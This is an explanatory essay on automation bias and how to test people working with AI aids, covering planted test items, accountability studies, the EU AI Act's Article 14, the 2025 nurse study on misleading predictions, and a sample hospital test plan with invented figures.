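Research on visual search gives good reason to expect planted items to help. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching artificial images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. In 2007, Wolfe's group used simulated baggage X-rays to test several ways of preventing this increase in misses, and most of them failed. A short burst of frequent targets, with feedback on every answer, did work. People then kept detecting targets well during a longer period with rare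 targets and no feedback.

The rarity of targets had mainly made people less willing to report one, rather than less able to see it. The bursts of practice made them more willing again, so they should also increase false alarms. An airport that plants one image among many ordinary bags does not give its screeners such concentrated practice.

Evidence from airports themselves is weaker. An airport that tests all its screeners has no comparison group, so high scores on the planted images do not show that planting them kept screeners alert. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) used such scores to study screeners at work and found that detection still declined during a shift when bags came through quickly. Planted items are more clearly useful for measurement, if there are enough of them. A screener who finds 40 of 50 has an estimated detection rate of 80%, but the true rate could easily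 be from 67% to 89%.

An employer testing someone who works with an AI aid has to plant wrong advice as well as a difficult case. A hospital could add an old mammogram with a known cancer to a radiologist's list and hide the AI's mark. It would need a dependable way to remove the test from the records before anyone acted on it. This is easier with a coding agent, because the software can stop the planted command from running. The vendor that showed dangerous commands to Claude Code's testers did so once per person. It is not known whether regular tests would keep users attentive through hundreds of prompts.

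### Which kinds of accountability help

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly simulated flights with an aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable for anything. Making students accountable for how fast they responded or how well they tracked a moving target did not have this benefit.

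The result is unsurprising because a student who has to defend a tracking score has a reason to watch the target, and the gauges are elsewhere on the screen. Many employers measure speed because it is easy to measure, but doing so may make workers less attentive to the aid's mistakes.

In the 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, by contrast, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots know that they answer for the safety of the flight, so the instruction may have added little. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

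Accountability can also backfire, as Woods's argument about blame suggests. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. Before deciding, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know what answer their audience wants. A hospital that asks for a written reason only when a doctor disagrees with the AI fails the last condition, because doctors can tell that agreeing is less trouble.

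### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in the use of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. Providers must enable the people who oversee these systems to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

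Article 14 was due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed that to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices.

Awareness alone is a low standard. Of the Berlin participants who had only heard that the aid could fail, 80% missed the first fault it did not report. The pilots who acted on a false fire warning also said they knew better. A provider that put a warning about automation bias in the manual might satisfy this part of the article without changing people's behaviour much. The training by Skitka and colleagues suggests that thorough instruction can reduce commission errors, but it gives no reason to expect fewer omission errors.

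Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to detect anomalies is closer to what matters, because an employer can test that ability by planting anomalies. But the article sets no minimum level of detection and does not require overseers to practise with failures. A separate article obliges organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not say how to check that they have them.

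For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because Skitka's pairs of students, who worked together, did no better than individuals. A second officer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match provides little additional check.

In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods object that rules such as Article 14 call for human oversight without examining how AI changes people's decisions. This describes the text of Article 14 fairly, but such laws leave much of the detail to technical standards, which could require tests of people and AI together.

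### Why accuracy is not enough

The Act also requires providers to state how accurate a high-risk system is. A buyer can't tell from that figure how well staff will perform with the system, because the joint error rate also depends on which wrong advice staff accept and which right advice they reject.

Suppose two aids are each right in 90% of cases, and people reject 2% of right advice from either. People accept 20% of the first aid's mistakes, which are glaring, and 90% of the second's, which are plausible. The joint error rate is then 3.8% with the first aid and 10.8% with the second. For staff who get 10% of cases wrong unaided, the first aid prevents most errors and the second adds a few, even though both would be advertised with the same accuracy.

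Testing the staff and the AI separately does not show how well they will perform together. Even if people working alone do well on the cases the AI tends to get wrong, they may not correct its errors, because seeing its answer may make them worse at those cases.

In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe a method for testing how people perform with an aid that sometimes fails. Testers choose a range of cases in which the aid does well, moderately and badly, then compare how people perform with and without it. For a patient who is about to need emergency care, a predicted emergency risk of 90% is right, 45% is mildly wrong, and 5% is badly wrong.

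The testers then plot joint performance against difficulty. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* explains that the graph is meant to expose brittleness. Two aids can have the same average score even if people's performance declines gradually with one and drops sharply with the other.

Morey and Rayo also have a more ambitious use for the curve, which is to predict how people and the aid will perform in situations nobody has tested. This works only if the testers' scale of difficulty captures whatever makes the new situation hard, and it may not capture a failure the designers never imagined. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) called some related methods for measuring how teams handle unexpected events promising, but said such methods needed more development and validation.

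### The nurse study

In the largest test of this kind, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, Morey, Rayo and Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten historical intensive care cases. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants saw each patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. A good assessor would give high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

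Participants worked under four conditions:

- no AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages express the change in participants' ratings of concern as a share of the gap between their unaided ratings for emergencies and for other cases. If they had rated emergencies three points higher on average when unaided, a loss of 100% would be a shift of three points in the wrong direction, enough for them to rate a typical emergency like a typical stable patient.

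The AI struggled with some cases that unaided nurses found easy, so the two seemed to complement each other. But participants consistently got those cases wrong when the screen showed a misleading prediction. Adding annotations made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

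Morey, Rayo and Woods believe that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, rather than simply leading them to make less effort or leave the decision to the machine. Their further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. This explanation fits the results, but ratings of concern are less direct evidence of how people reached a judgement than the Berlin researchers' logs.

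Despite these results, the AI could still do more good than harm in a hospital. The midpoints of the two ranges are a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If the AI's predictions were always either at their best or at their worst, people would still do better on average with it as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading (60/168). Most real predictions would fall somewhere in between. But a better average would not help the patients whose emergencies the AI led nurses to overlook, which is why the researchers insist on reporting good and bad performance separately.

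With 462 participants, the study measured people's responses to these ten patients precisely. It is much weaker evidence about other patients, because only a few of the ten could have had badly misleading predictions, and those few may have been unusual. Nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how much experience protects against misleading predictions. Participants had no real patient to examine or colleague to consult, and they rated their concern rather than deciding on treatment.

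The method's developers acknowledge in AI Frontiers that it is also slower and more expensive than an automatic test of the AI alone. They warn against using it to find and patch faults one at a time, since every test misses some failures and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather testers learn how to help people notice and recover from failures of any kind.

### A test plan for one aid

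Suppose a hospital wants to test an AI that gives emergency doctors the probability that an X-ray shows a fracture. The figures in this plan are invented.

Each doctor reads 60 X-rays, half of them with a fracture. The hospital takes real AI outputs from its own archive. It includes X-rays of children and of old injuries, as well as images from an ageing scanner, because the AI's designers may not have planned for these cases. Specialists use later scans to determine the correct answers.

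| The AI's advice | Probability shown for a fracture | Probability shown for a healthy bone | X-rays per doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% or more | 20% or less | 48 |
| Mildly wrong | 30% to 45% | 55% to 70% | 6 |
| Badly wrong | 10% or less | 90% or more | 6 |

The aid gives correct advice on the first 20 X-rays so that doctors get used to it working before it fails. An error rate of one in five is still higher than they would see in normal work, and may make them more careful than usual.

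For comparison, the hospital randomly assigns half of the doctors to work without the AI, under the same time limit and interruptions. Each set of 60 X-rays goes to one doctor with the AI and one without. The sets come from a larger pool so that the result doesn't depend on six odd images.

**Separate scores.** The hospital scores the three kinds of advice separately, then weights each score by how often that kind of advice occurs in practice. The results might look like this:

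| The AI's advice | Share of normal work | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92% | 88% | 95% |
| Mildly wrong | 5% | 82% | 76% |
| Badly wrong | 3% | 80% | 65% |

Overall, doctors would be right in about 93% of cases with the AI and 87% without it. But if the AI were mildly wrong on 15% of children's X-rays and badly wrong on 25%, the same scores would put doctors' accuracy on those X-rays at 84.7% with the AI and 85.1% without it, which would give the hospital a reason to switch it off for children.

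**Sample.** The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 65% correct when the advice is badly wrong, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If every reading were independent, the number needed in each group would be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 135

Readings by the same doctor are not independent, because some doctors are better than others. If the correlation between them is 0.1, having each doctor do six readings multiplies the number of readings needed by 1 + 5 × 0.1, or 1.5. That makes about 203 readings, or 34 doctors, in each group.

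Missed fractures usually matter more than false alarms, but each doctor sees only three badly wrong X-rays of each type. Detecting the same fall for missed fractures alone would therefore take 54 doctors in each group. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 70% across all six X-rays, would take 73 in each group. Few emergency departments have that many doctors, so several hospitals would probably have to run the test together.
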